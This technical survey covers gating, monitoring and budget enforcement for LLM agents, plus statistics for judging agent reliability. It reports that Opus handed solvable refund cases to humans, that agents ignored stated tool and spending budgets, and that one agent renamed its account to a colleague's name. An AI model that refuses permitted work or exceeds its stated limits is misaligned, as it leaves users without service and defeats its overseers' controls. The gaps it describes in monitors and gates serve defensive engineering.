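A contract is a triple $(V, \varphi_A, \varphi_G)$. $V$ is the set of predicates, $\varphi_A$ an assumption about the agent's environment, and $\varphi_G$ the guarantee that the agent owes while the assumption holds. After each event, the gate gives the contract one of three values, where $u$ is the run so far:

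$$[\![C]\!](u) = \begin{cases} \text{IDLE} & \text{if no continuation of } u \text{ can satisfy } \varphi_A \\ \text{FAIL} & \text{if some continuation can satisfy } \varphi_A \text{ but none can satisfy } \varphi_G \\ \text{ACTIVE} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A run can be ACTIVE while an obligation is still unmet. For example, the rule $G(\text{refund} \to F\,\text{confirm})$ requires a confirmation at some point after every refund. After a refund, the gate does not block any action under this rule, because the agent could still confirm later. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent to confirm, and the contract fails if it still does not. For a stricter rule, the contract's author can replace $F$ with $X$, so that the gate rejects any next action other than the confirmation. The agent can still stop without confirming, because the gate cannot make it act.

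ContrAgent's developers tested it on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, using 40 tasks in each of seven fields such as banking and hotels. The procedure permits some of the requests and forbids others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
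| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompted agent's score on forbidden tasks fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's score stayed at 98%. However, ContrAgent's agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks. This is good evidence that enforcement does not depend on the model, although the amount of useful work the agent completes does.

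The judging model's poor result may be due more to that particular judge than to judges in general. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, found no significant difference in task success between its gate and a language model that verified each change. The gate needed about 3 microseconds per decision, while the verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations. With a locally run model as the verifier, the share of tasks solved in all five runs was 16 percentage points lower than with the gate.

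ContrAgent's 98% also depends on the test. The same contracts caught 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models, and only 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent in the live test. Perfect information about the most influential predicate raised the overall figure by only 0.3 points, so ContrAgent's developers attribute the remaining misses to behaviour that no contract covered.

Replaying logs also helps auditors, because the same log and contract always yield the same verdict. A customer's lawyer and the shop's own staff can each repeat the check and compare results.

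### Soteria and rules over whole traces

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a gate with a plan that software verifies before the agent acts. Each tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. A payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and return a confirmation number. Policy rules cover the whole trace. "No cancellation before the agent has read the booking" is

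$$\forall c{:}\,\text{Cancel}.\ \exists r{:}\,\text{Read}.\ \ r \prec c \,\wedge\, r.\text{id} = c.\text{id},$$

where $\prec$ means "happened before". A similar rule requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier reading of the same reservation, which rules out an invented figure. It tracks where the number came from and does not check the arithmetic.

The model first writes a plan with steps and branches. A program verifier then checks that every call in the plan meets its tool's precondition, that no branch leads to a dead end, and that every complete path obeys the policy. If a check fails, the model receives a diagnosis and can revise the plan, with up to eight retries in the main tests. When the retries run out, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan.

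The agent can depart from the plan while it works, so a monitor examines each proposed call. It checks the call's precondition, provisionally adds the call to the trace and blocks the call if the longer trace would break a rule. After an allowed call, the monitor compares the result with the postcondition. A mismatch ends the run, because it means the tool's description was wrong. When the task ends, the monitor checks for unmet obligations.

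The tests covered 207 tasks and four models, with one attempt per task. Every Soteria run obeyed all the rules, while no alternative did so in more than 93% of runs on any combination of model and benchmark. When Soteria's rules were translated into AgentSpec's format, between 46.5% and 93% of runs were free of violations. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, show how task completion changed. The agent without a gate had the policy in its prompt.

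| Tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed with no violation, no gate | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, no gate | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail service (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Long jobs with files and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

A working monitor was certain to produce a perfect compliance rate, because He and colleagues measured compliance with the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The rate is evidence that the software worked, but it is little evidence that the rules match the airline's policy.

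The monitor was also needed for full compliance. On the airline tasks, adding it to verified plans raised the share of runs without violations from 80% to 100% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 58% to 100% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The plan seems to explain much of the gain in completed tasks. Without it, Opus often found all the information needed for a retail customer's request but then handed the case to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. On the long jobs, however, Soteria's agent completed fewer tasks than the agent without a gate. Soteria's advantage over other gates can also be small. In five repeated airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

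### A proof with every call

A fixed rule can block harmless actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family that allows an agent 2,000 euros for three hotel nights. A cap of 600 euros per night protects the budget, but it rejects one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which total 1,900. The paper's contract states only what must remain true, here that spending never exceeds 2,000 euros. The agent may take any action if it supplies a proof, in a formal language, that the contract will still hold.

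Let $C(s)$ mean that state $s$ satisfies the contract. Each tool $T$ has a model $D_T(i,s,s')$, which lists every state $s'$ that may arise while the tool runs on input $i$ from state $s$. The agent sees only part of the state, its view $v$. To make the call, it must prove

$$\forall s.\ \big(\text{View}(s)=v \wedge C(s)\big) \Rightarrow \big(\exists s'.\, D_T(i,s,s')\big) \wedge \big(\forall s'.\, D_T(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big),$$

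where $s$ ranges over the states in which the contract is in force. In every such state that fits what the agent can see, the model must cover the call, and every possible outcome must satisfy the contract. The requirement that at least one outcome exists keeps out calls that the model does not describe, for which a claim about "all outcomes" would be true but empty.

Suppose the agent has booked the 900-euro night and proposes another at 500 euros. According to the tool's model, the booking will either cost at most 500 euros, including fees, or fail and cost nothing. The agent can therefore prove that total spending will be at most 1,400 euros. If it proposed a 1,200-euro room instead, total spending could reach 2,100 euros. The required statement would then be false, so no valid proof of it would exist.

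Ciliberto and colleagues call their gate the Airlock. It writes the statement to be proved itself, using the contract and the view, then checks the agent's proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is quick even when finding it was hard. Because prices or messages may change while the agent searches for a proof, the proof must also cover a stated number of the Airlock's own maintenance steps between the view and the call.

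Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract then holds at every instant from its start to its close, whatever the agent requests. The theorem assumes that:

- the checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the tool models include everything the tools can do;
- the contract starts in a compliant state, and the Airlock's maintenance keeps it there;
- the Airlock runs as specified.

The result extends from the Airlock's records to the world under three further assumptions: the records stay accurate, the clauses are strong enough to give the protection the parties want, and the agent can act only through the Airlock. Neither the result nor its extension requires the agent to behave well.

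The design was formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but not tested with agents, so there are no measured rates of compliance or task completion. Requiring proofs could severely limit what agents can do, because an agent that cannot find a proof in time cannot act, and no general procedure finds a proof for every true statement.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests a more modest use of Lean, a gate that checks each call against a policy written in that language. On customer-service tasks with five Qwen models, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. Task success did not change significantly when the gate explained its refusals. The agents did not have to write proofs, however, so the experiment does not show whether they could do so fast enough for the Airlock.

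### What the proofs leave out

All these guarantees only ensure that actions follow the rules, and a rule can be wrong. The airline policy in Soteria's tests sets compensation at 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 dollars for a delayed one. The published formula accepts either amount, and a separate formula requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed, so an agent that pays the cancellation rate for a delay breaks neither. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but, by oversight, does not require their dates to match. They suggest that software could search for such unwanted but compliant outcomes and show them to the parties before they sign.

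A tool's description can also be wrong. Suppose the shop's payment service sometimes completes a refund after reporting a timeout. If the description lists "nothing paid" as the only outcome of a timeout, the gate may allow a second refund. Soteria's check of the result may expose the error, but only after the shop has paid twice. The Airlock's proofs would cover this case if the description listed both outcomes, so someone has to know that both can happen.

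A gate cannot control effects outside the interface it covers, such as a colleague refunding the same order by hand. The guarantee fails if the agent has any other access to the payment system, so Ciliberto and colleagues keep the credentials with the Airlock and run the agent in an isolated environment. The gate also relies on its log being accurate. ContrAgent assumes that the surrounding software reports events correctly, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats reliable records of where data came from as a prerequisite for any rule that depends on history.

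Some qualities have no exact test. A program can check that the agent sent the customer a message, but not that the message was kind. In its developers' test on 571 recorded conversations, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe ones, and the ones it missed depended on the meaning of the text. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert" to judge such qualities. The expert could be a fixed language model that rates hotels. The Airlock can then guarantee that the agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, but how well the rating predicts whether a family would enjoy the hotel depends on how good the rater is.

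### Guaranteed compliance and correct work

When an external check can refuse an agent's actions, how much work gets done depends partly on what the agent does after a refusal. In ContrAgent's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after a refusal, although it was allowed to. Sankar and colleagues found that four of their five models had higher task success when the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint than when it was a bare denial.

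An agent can also complete a task while breaking rules. ContrAgent's developers examined recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 served retail customers, with four attempts at each task. Claude reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 60% of the tasks, but there was no task on which it also obeyed every rule in all four. Excluding a single rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, raises the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts from zero to 59%. A compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules it counts and how much each one matters.

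The gap is widest when the refund agent wrongly turns a customer away. Suppose it misreads a delivery date and tells the owner of the 38-dollar kettle that the 30 days have passed. It proposes no payment, so the payment gate has nothing to examine. The contract's rule on refusals covers this mistake, but someone has to find it by comparing the refusal with the order record.

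## Experiments on budgets, step limits and deadlines

An agent can run up a large bill by repeating permitted actions, even if a gate checks every action it proposes. Rule R10 of the refund contract therefore limits each run to twenty tool calls, one dollar of computing and ten minutes. Ye and Tan open their paper with a runaway loop between two agents that reportedly cost 47,000 dollars, and they distinguish soft limits from hard ones. A soft limit appears in the model's prompt, often with a running total, and works only if the model keeps to it. Software outside the model enforces a hard limit by counting what the agent has used and ending the run when it reaches the limit, whatever the model does.

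### Why a run can overshoot a hard limit

Software can count tool calls exactly, so it can enforce a limit of 20 by blocking the twenty-first. A spending limit is harder to enforce because the provider reports the tokens used by a model call only after the call returns. A counter that adds up the cost of past calls therefore can't prevent the current call from exceeding the limit, though it can block the next one. Suppose the refund agent has a limit of one dollar and has spent 97 cents, and its next call will cost six cents. The counter allows the call because spending is still below the limit, and the run ends at $1.03.

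A deployer can close most of this gap by reserving the highest possible cost in advance. Let $s$ be the amount spent so far, $n$ an upper estimate of the tokens in the next prompt, $m$ the maximum length set for the output, and $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ the prices per token. With a budget of $B$, the software allows the call only if

$$s + p_{in}\,n + p_{out}\,m \le B.$$

At 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens, the software reserves six cents for a call with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and at most 2,000 tokens of output, so it refuses the call when spending is already at 97 cents. When a call returns, the software replaces the reservation with the actual cost.

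Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, compared reservation with five common safeguards on a task where the agent keeps retrying, under a cap of two cents. Three of the safeguards limited the number of steps, and two added up costs after each call. Each of the five overshot the cap in all 30 of its runs, while reservation never did. The runs used temperature zero and were nearly identical, so each set of 30 provides little more evidence than a single run. Better evidence comes from 160 runs at temperatures from 0 to 1.0, in which reservation had no overshoots and no mistaken refusals.

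In Khan's comparison, Ye and Tan's software stayed within the budget when it checked the worst-case cost before each call, and so did a four-line counter using the same estimate. Ye and Tan state that a contract cannot prevent a single expensive call from exceeding the budget, but these results show that the limitation applies to counting after the call.

Reservation leaves some of the budget unused. In a trial with a five-cent cap, Khan's software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending 4.04 cents. Tasks cost about 0.18 cents on average, but the software reserved roughly one cent for each, five to six times the actual cost, and only 0.96 cents remained. The method also works only if the output limit covers everything the provider charges for. Khan warns that providers bill some reasoning models' hidden tokens outside that limit, so deployers of those models also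 need the provider's own controls.

### What the Agent Contracts experiments measured

Ye and Tan ran four experiments, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, small models that are now old. In the main experiment, a coding agent wrote Python programs, and a reviewing agent tested them and approved them or asked for changes. The agents attempted 70 problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty, once with limits and once without.

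| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Variance of tokens | 5.29 billion | 10.1 million |
| Average rounds of revision | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90%, and its variance fell by a factor of about 525. The reduction in tokens was larger on medium problems (92%) than on easy ones (76%). The difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

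The experiment cannot show which limit produced the saving, because several things changed at once. The limited agents had a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds instead of six, a cap on model calls, and prompts that told them how much they had used. The token budget probably contributed least. Given the average of 3,461 tokens and the reported variance, none of the 70 limited runs can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the limit. Fewer calls explain only part of the saving, since the number of calls halved while tokens per call fell about fivefold. Shorter conversations may explain the rest, or the prompts may have made the agents more concise.

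The success result is also too weak for a deployer to treat as evidence of equal quality. The limited agents solved 37 problems and the unlimited ones 42. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% interval for the limits' effect on the success rate that runs from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of 2.

The crisis experiment has the same weakness. A single agent wrote urgent public messages for 24 scenarios, with or without a quality threshold and a limit on revisions. The limits cut token use by 23% (p = 0.005). Ye and Tan call message quality with and without the limits "statistically equivalent" because the difference had a p-value of 0.32, but a high p-value in a small sample doesn't establish equivalence. Limits can also help an agent finish, though the evidence is a single case in which the unlimited agent kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything, while the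 limited agent did submit.

Only one of the four experiments varied a deadline. The model solved 50 logic puzzles in three speed modes:

| Mode | Reasoning effort | Deadline | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between resources and quality, since the balanced mode used 75% more tokens than the urgent one and had a success rate 16 points higher (p ≈ 0.05). But reasoning effort and deadline changed together, and the timeouts suggest that the deadline may explain the difference. If a timed-out puzzle counts as a failure, 13 of the urgent mode's 15 failures were timeouts, as were 5 of the balanced mode's 7. Each mode then gave only two wrong answers, so the whole difference comes from timeouts. Some of the puzzles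 that timed out may have been too hard for the urgent mode at any deadline, so the experiment would need to vary the two settings separately to distinguish their effects.

### Telling the agent about its budget

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a token cap from the effect of announcing it. An agent using an open model with 30 billion parameters had to repair 136 short faulty programs, with four runs per program in each condition. The cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts per run, and the software reserved room for the output before each call. As a placebo, one group of capped runs received an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead of the budget announcement.

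| Condition | Solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, nothing added to the prompt | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, nothing added | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap reduced the tokens used per solved task by a factor of about twelve and lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.0). The "uncapped" runs had a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. A quarter of them reached it, and those runs must account for most of the tokens used without the cap. Much of the saving therefore came from cutting short runs that were failing anyway, but the cap also stopped many that would have succeeded.

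Nabi and colleagues found that telling the agent its budget raised success by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, but an irrelevant upfront sentence raised it by 7.2. They conclude that the content of the announcement added nothing. A countdown after every attempt also did no better than an irrelevant line in the same place. They tested only one wording of the irrelevant upfront sentence, so it is unclear why an extra sentence helps. The size of the budget clearly mattered. On a second set of 18 programs, the agent solved 63.0% with enough tokens for one attempt, 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four.

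Results differ when the budget is a number of actions. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) told web-search agents how many searches and page visits they had left. With ten of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on difficult questions rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. The informed agent also used more of its allowance and cost 6.8 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for the uninformed agent. With ten times the allowance, an uninformed agent reached 12.6% accuracy at 9.9 cents per question. The contrast with Nabi's result may arise because an agent can count its remaining searches but can't reliably estimate how many tokens it will use. But Liu and colleagues had no placebo, and they also advised the informed agent on how to use its budget, so part of the gain may not come from knowing how many actions remained.

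Agents do not reliably keep to a budget stated only in the prompt, even a countable one. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that most of its models systematically made more tool calls than the prompt allowed. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave agents priced tools and a stated budget for each task. On tasks where a cheap search was enough, Claude Sonnet overspent 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. GPT-5.4 instead spent too little. It never used the expensive research tools when its budget was too small for them, and used them in only 3% of cases when the budget was large enough.

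In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of five models in four kinds of task. At each turn, they asked the model that had produced the run to estimate how much more of the budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. In every kind of task, every model underestimated what it would need more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A deployer can therefore use the model's judgement to stop a run early, but still needs a hard limit for runs in which the model keeps overestimating its chance of success.

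### Sharing a budget among sub-agents

An agent often hands parts of a task to other agents, which then spend from the same budget. Ye and Tan require the parent to divide its budget $B$ so that the shares $b_i$ add up to no more than $B$. If $c_i$ is what sub-agent $i$ actually uses, total spending stays within the budget when

$$\sum_i c_i \le \sum_i b_i \le B.$$

The parent can check the right-hand inequality by adding up the shares as it hands them out, but the left-hand one holds only if the sub-agents also keep to their shares.

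In Ye and Tan's fourth experiment, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked in sequence on 50 topics, with 100,000 tokens in total and at most six web searches for the researcher. Ye and Tan report "zero conservation violations", but this refers to the tokens allocated to each agent, not the tokens they used. One agent was allocated 40,000 tokens but used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. If the other two had used the remaining 60,000, the total would have reached 116,000 and still not counted as a violation. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower with limits than without, but most of that difference came from one disastrous run without limits. With that run excluded, the variance was 1.4 times lower.

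*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a check of the agents' budget shares that finishes before the first model call. Its proof that the agents stay within the total budget also assumes that software keeps each agent within its share.

Sub-agents that run at the same time can also overspend a shared budget. Khan gave three of them 60 units of money to share. Each checked the balance before its call and recorded the call's cost afterwards, so all three saw a balance of 60 and together they spent 69 in every one of 30 trials. A lock that let only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money prevented this, but each call needed a reservation of 31, so only one agent could run. Giving each agent a separate share of 20 also prevented overspending, but then none could start. All three finished when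 there were 100 units to divide, which shows that a safe division can require much more money than the agents spend.

A lost reply can cause overspending even when a budget is divided correctly among agents. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a budget for two payments, one for each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request but receives no answer, so the software assumes failure and returns A's share to the parent. B spends that share on another payment, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two. The paper's remedy is to keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until the payment service proves whether it happened. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, likewise charges the maximum when the outcome of a call is unclear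 and no better measurement exists. As a result, some money may stay locked even though nobody spent it.

### Which errors a limit can reach

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied what goes wrong in long tasks and which controls could have helped. They analysed 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents and traced each failure back to the earliest error that led to it. In the larger of their two collections, the median position of that error was 18% of the way through the run.

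In one recorded run, given as an illustration, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A limit on turns without progress would have ended the wait, but it would not have restored the account's name or obtained the code.

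The agents usually had the information they needed to notice the error. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. For each run, Wang and colleagues also listed every type of control that could have detected the problem and acted on it:

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
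|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task contract fixed before the run | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 43% |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

The stopping rule's 40% is an upper estimate of what it could correct, because detecting a stalled run does not complete the task. Of the 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong output and only 23 with no answer. The high figure for contracts gives some support for writing down the task and its conditions beforehand, because in 13 runs the error arose while the system was setting up the task. This was mostly because a manager agent passed on a garbled question or a different one.

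These percentages are a language model's judgements about recorded runs. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the controls added, and no human checked a sample of the model's annotations. For the larger collection, they compared the model's results with existing human labels, and the two placed the error within one step of each other in 59% of runs. The tasks were mostly research questions and programming, and almost none of the runs changed a shared system, so the figures provide little evidence about agents that make payments.

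### Setting the refund agent's limits

For the refund agent, the limit of twenty tool calls can be exact if the software counts retries and the calls of any sub-agents. To enforce the one-dollar limit, the software must reserve money before each model call. The ten-minute limit needs a clock that can interrupt a call in progress, because a slow call can overrun if the software checks the time only between actions. Interrupting a payment does not cancel it, so the payment stays recorded as uncertain until the shop has checked the ledger. The software can also enforce the list of permitted tools mechanically.

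None of these experiments shows that twenty calls or one dollar is the right limit. Nabi and colleagues set their caps based on how much the agent used on practice tasks, and the shop could do the same with a sample of old refund requests. It should also record how many live runs hit each limit. R10 sends those cases to the supervisor, so a tight limit takes up staff time and delays the refund, but the customer can still receive it.

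An agent can also stay well inside every limit and still refund the wrong item, in five tool calls and less than a minute.

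## How many runs it takes to judge an agent

A shop that wants to know how often its agent refunds the wrong item has to run the agent many times and count the mistakes. The refund contract also did not specify how reliably the agent must meet each rule in tests. Both cases require estimating from the number of successful runs how the agent will perform in future, and a small number of runs supports much weaker conclusions than most people expect.

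### One success in k runs, or k successes

Testers measure repeated success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. The two are equal for a single run, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether the user can discard failed runs. A programmer with good automatic tests can let an agent attempt a repair five times and keep an attempt that works, so pass@5 is the relevant measure. A shop using an agent to handle payments can't do this, because each customer gets only one run. The shop needs every run to succeed, so pass^k is more relevant.

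Suppose a tester runs one task $n$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed. The standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The second formula gives the share of possible groups of $k$ runs from the $n$ that contain only successes. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate of 80% to the eighth power instead gives 16.8%.

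The two answers differ so much because ten runs are too few. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 80%, so that its true pass^8 is 16.8%. Ten runs could then turn out as follows:

| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

The formula is used because its estimates average exactly 16.8% over many repetitions of the experiment, but any single experiment gives an answer that is far too high, far too low or slightly off. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power gives less erratic answers, but they are too high on average. Neither method can make up for having only ten runs. Eight successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94% (a 95% interval), and so with a pass^8 anywhere from 0.3% to 63%.

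Averaging the estimates over many tasks makes them much steadier. The average can also distinguish between agents with the same overall success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of all runs. One always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^8 is 80%. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 16.8%. The first agent's owner can find the tasks it fails and send them to a person. That wouldn't work for the second agent, because its owner cannot tell in advance which runs will fail.

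### What a clean record proves

Suppose the contract's owner declares that the agent must settle at least 95% of refund requests correctly. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $0.95^n$, and a worse agent has a lower chance. For 59 runs the probability is 4.9%. A tester who passes the agent only after 59 straight successes will therefore wrongly pass an agent below the threshold less than 5% of the time, which is what it means to show the threshold "with 95% confidence". Stricter thresholds need many more runs:

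| Success rate to be shown | Straight successes needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Some contracts require the agent to obey a rule in "100% of k trials", often with a small k. Ten clean runs are weak evidence of 100% compliance, because an agent that fails 26% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of producing them. If the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a month, that failure rate would mean about 260 mistakes a month. The requirement is still useful for hard rules, because a single failure, such as revealing a stranger's order, proves that the agent can break the rule.

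The 59-run test also fails many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 98% passes only 30% of the time, and one at 99% passes 55% of the time. Testers can improve these odds, without making a bad agent more likely to pass, by running more trials and tolerating some failures. Allowing up to one failure in 93 runs raises the 98% agent's chance of passing to 44%, and allowing up to two in 124 raises it to 55%.

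The tester has to choose the number of runs and permitted failures beforehand. Someone who starts counting again after every failure will eventually get 59 clean runs from an unfit agent. An agent that succeeds in exactly 95% of runs has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 such attempts.

The choice of requests also matters. Spreading the runs over many requests gives a better estimate of how many customers get a correct answer. If the shop draws 59 past requests at random and runs each once, the result applies to its ordinary traffic, whereas the result of running one request for a 38-dollar kettle 59 times applies only to that request. The shop still needs repeats of the same request to find out whether a failure is occasional or permanent.

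### Reaching a verdict with fewer runs

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. The software uses the standard Wilson method to compute a 95% interval for the agent's true success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the declared threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive, and the owner should run more trials or have a person decide.

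Suppose the threshold is 85% and an agent's observed success rate is 90%. After 50 runs the verdict is inconclusive, because the lower end of the interval is 79%. After 100 runs the lower end is 83%, so the verdict is still inconclusive. After 200 runs it reaches 85%, and the agent passes. This rule is slightly stricter than the calculation above, since an agent needs 73 straight successes to pass a 95% threshold.

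Running a complex agent enough times to judge it is expensive. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars, so 100 runs of each of 50 test cases would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars every time the developers change something. Small drops in the success rate take the most runs to detect. By the paper's formula, detecting a drop from 93% to 71% takes about 48 runs of each version, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss. Detecting a drop from 95% to 90% takes about 470.

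Testing can take fewer runs if it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. AgentAssay uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible success rates, such as 90% and 80%, and keeps a running score. Each success lowers the score by $\ln(0.9/0.8) \approx 0.118$, and each failure raises it by $\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.693$. With the same two error risks, testing stops when the score falls to −2.25, and the agent passes, or when it rises to 2.89, and the agent fails. Twenty straight successes are enough to pass, and each failure cancels about six successes. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 54 runs if the true rate is either 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed length.

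The shorter test needs fewer runs partly because a pass shows only that the agent's true success rate is unlikely to be as low as 80%, not that it reaches 90%. After twenty clean runs, a true rate of 87% is still quite possible. A contract that promises customers 90% therefore needs the longer test.

In Bhardwaj's cost comparison, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, a 78% reduction. But every agent succeeded in every run, so the test always stopped at the same point. The reduction would be smaller for an agent close to the threshold, which would need more runs.

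AgentAssay also compares how agents behave, because a pass-or-fail verdict discards most of what a trace contains. It turns each trace into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including the mix of tools, the number of steps, the errors and the cost, and then tests whether the average fingerprint has changed between two versions. A shop could use this to notice that its agent has begun to look up each order three times, even though it still pays the right amount. In the comparison, the fingerprint test flagged changes 86% of the time, while the pass-or-fail test never did. But Bhardwaj had not yet tested the method on agents with deliberately introduced faults, so nobody knows how many of these reports were useful and how many were false alarms.

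The paper's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from reusing stored traces. This works when the rules change but the agent stays the same. If the shop adds a rule about recalled products, it can search last month's traces for violations without paying for any model calls. The shop can't do this after replacing the model, because the new agent has no traces yet.

### Twelve measures of reliability

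The broadest study of repeated runs so far is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. The second has the 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that remained after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

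The study divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures:

| Dimension | Measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Compare the five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, altered data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
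| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations | A language model reads the traces |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. The Brier score, based on the average squared gap between confidence and result, reflects both. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

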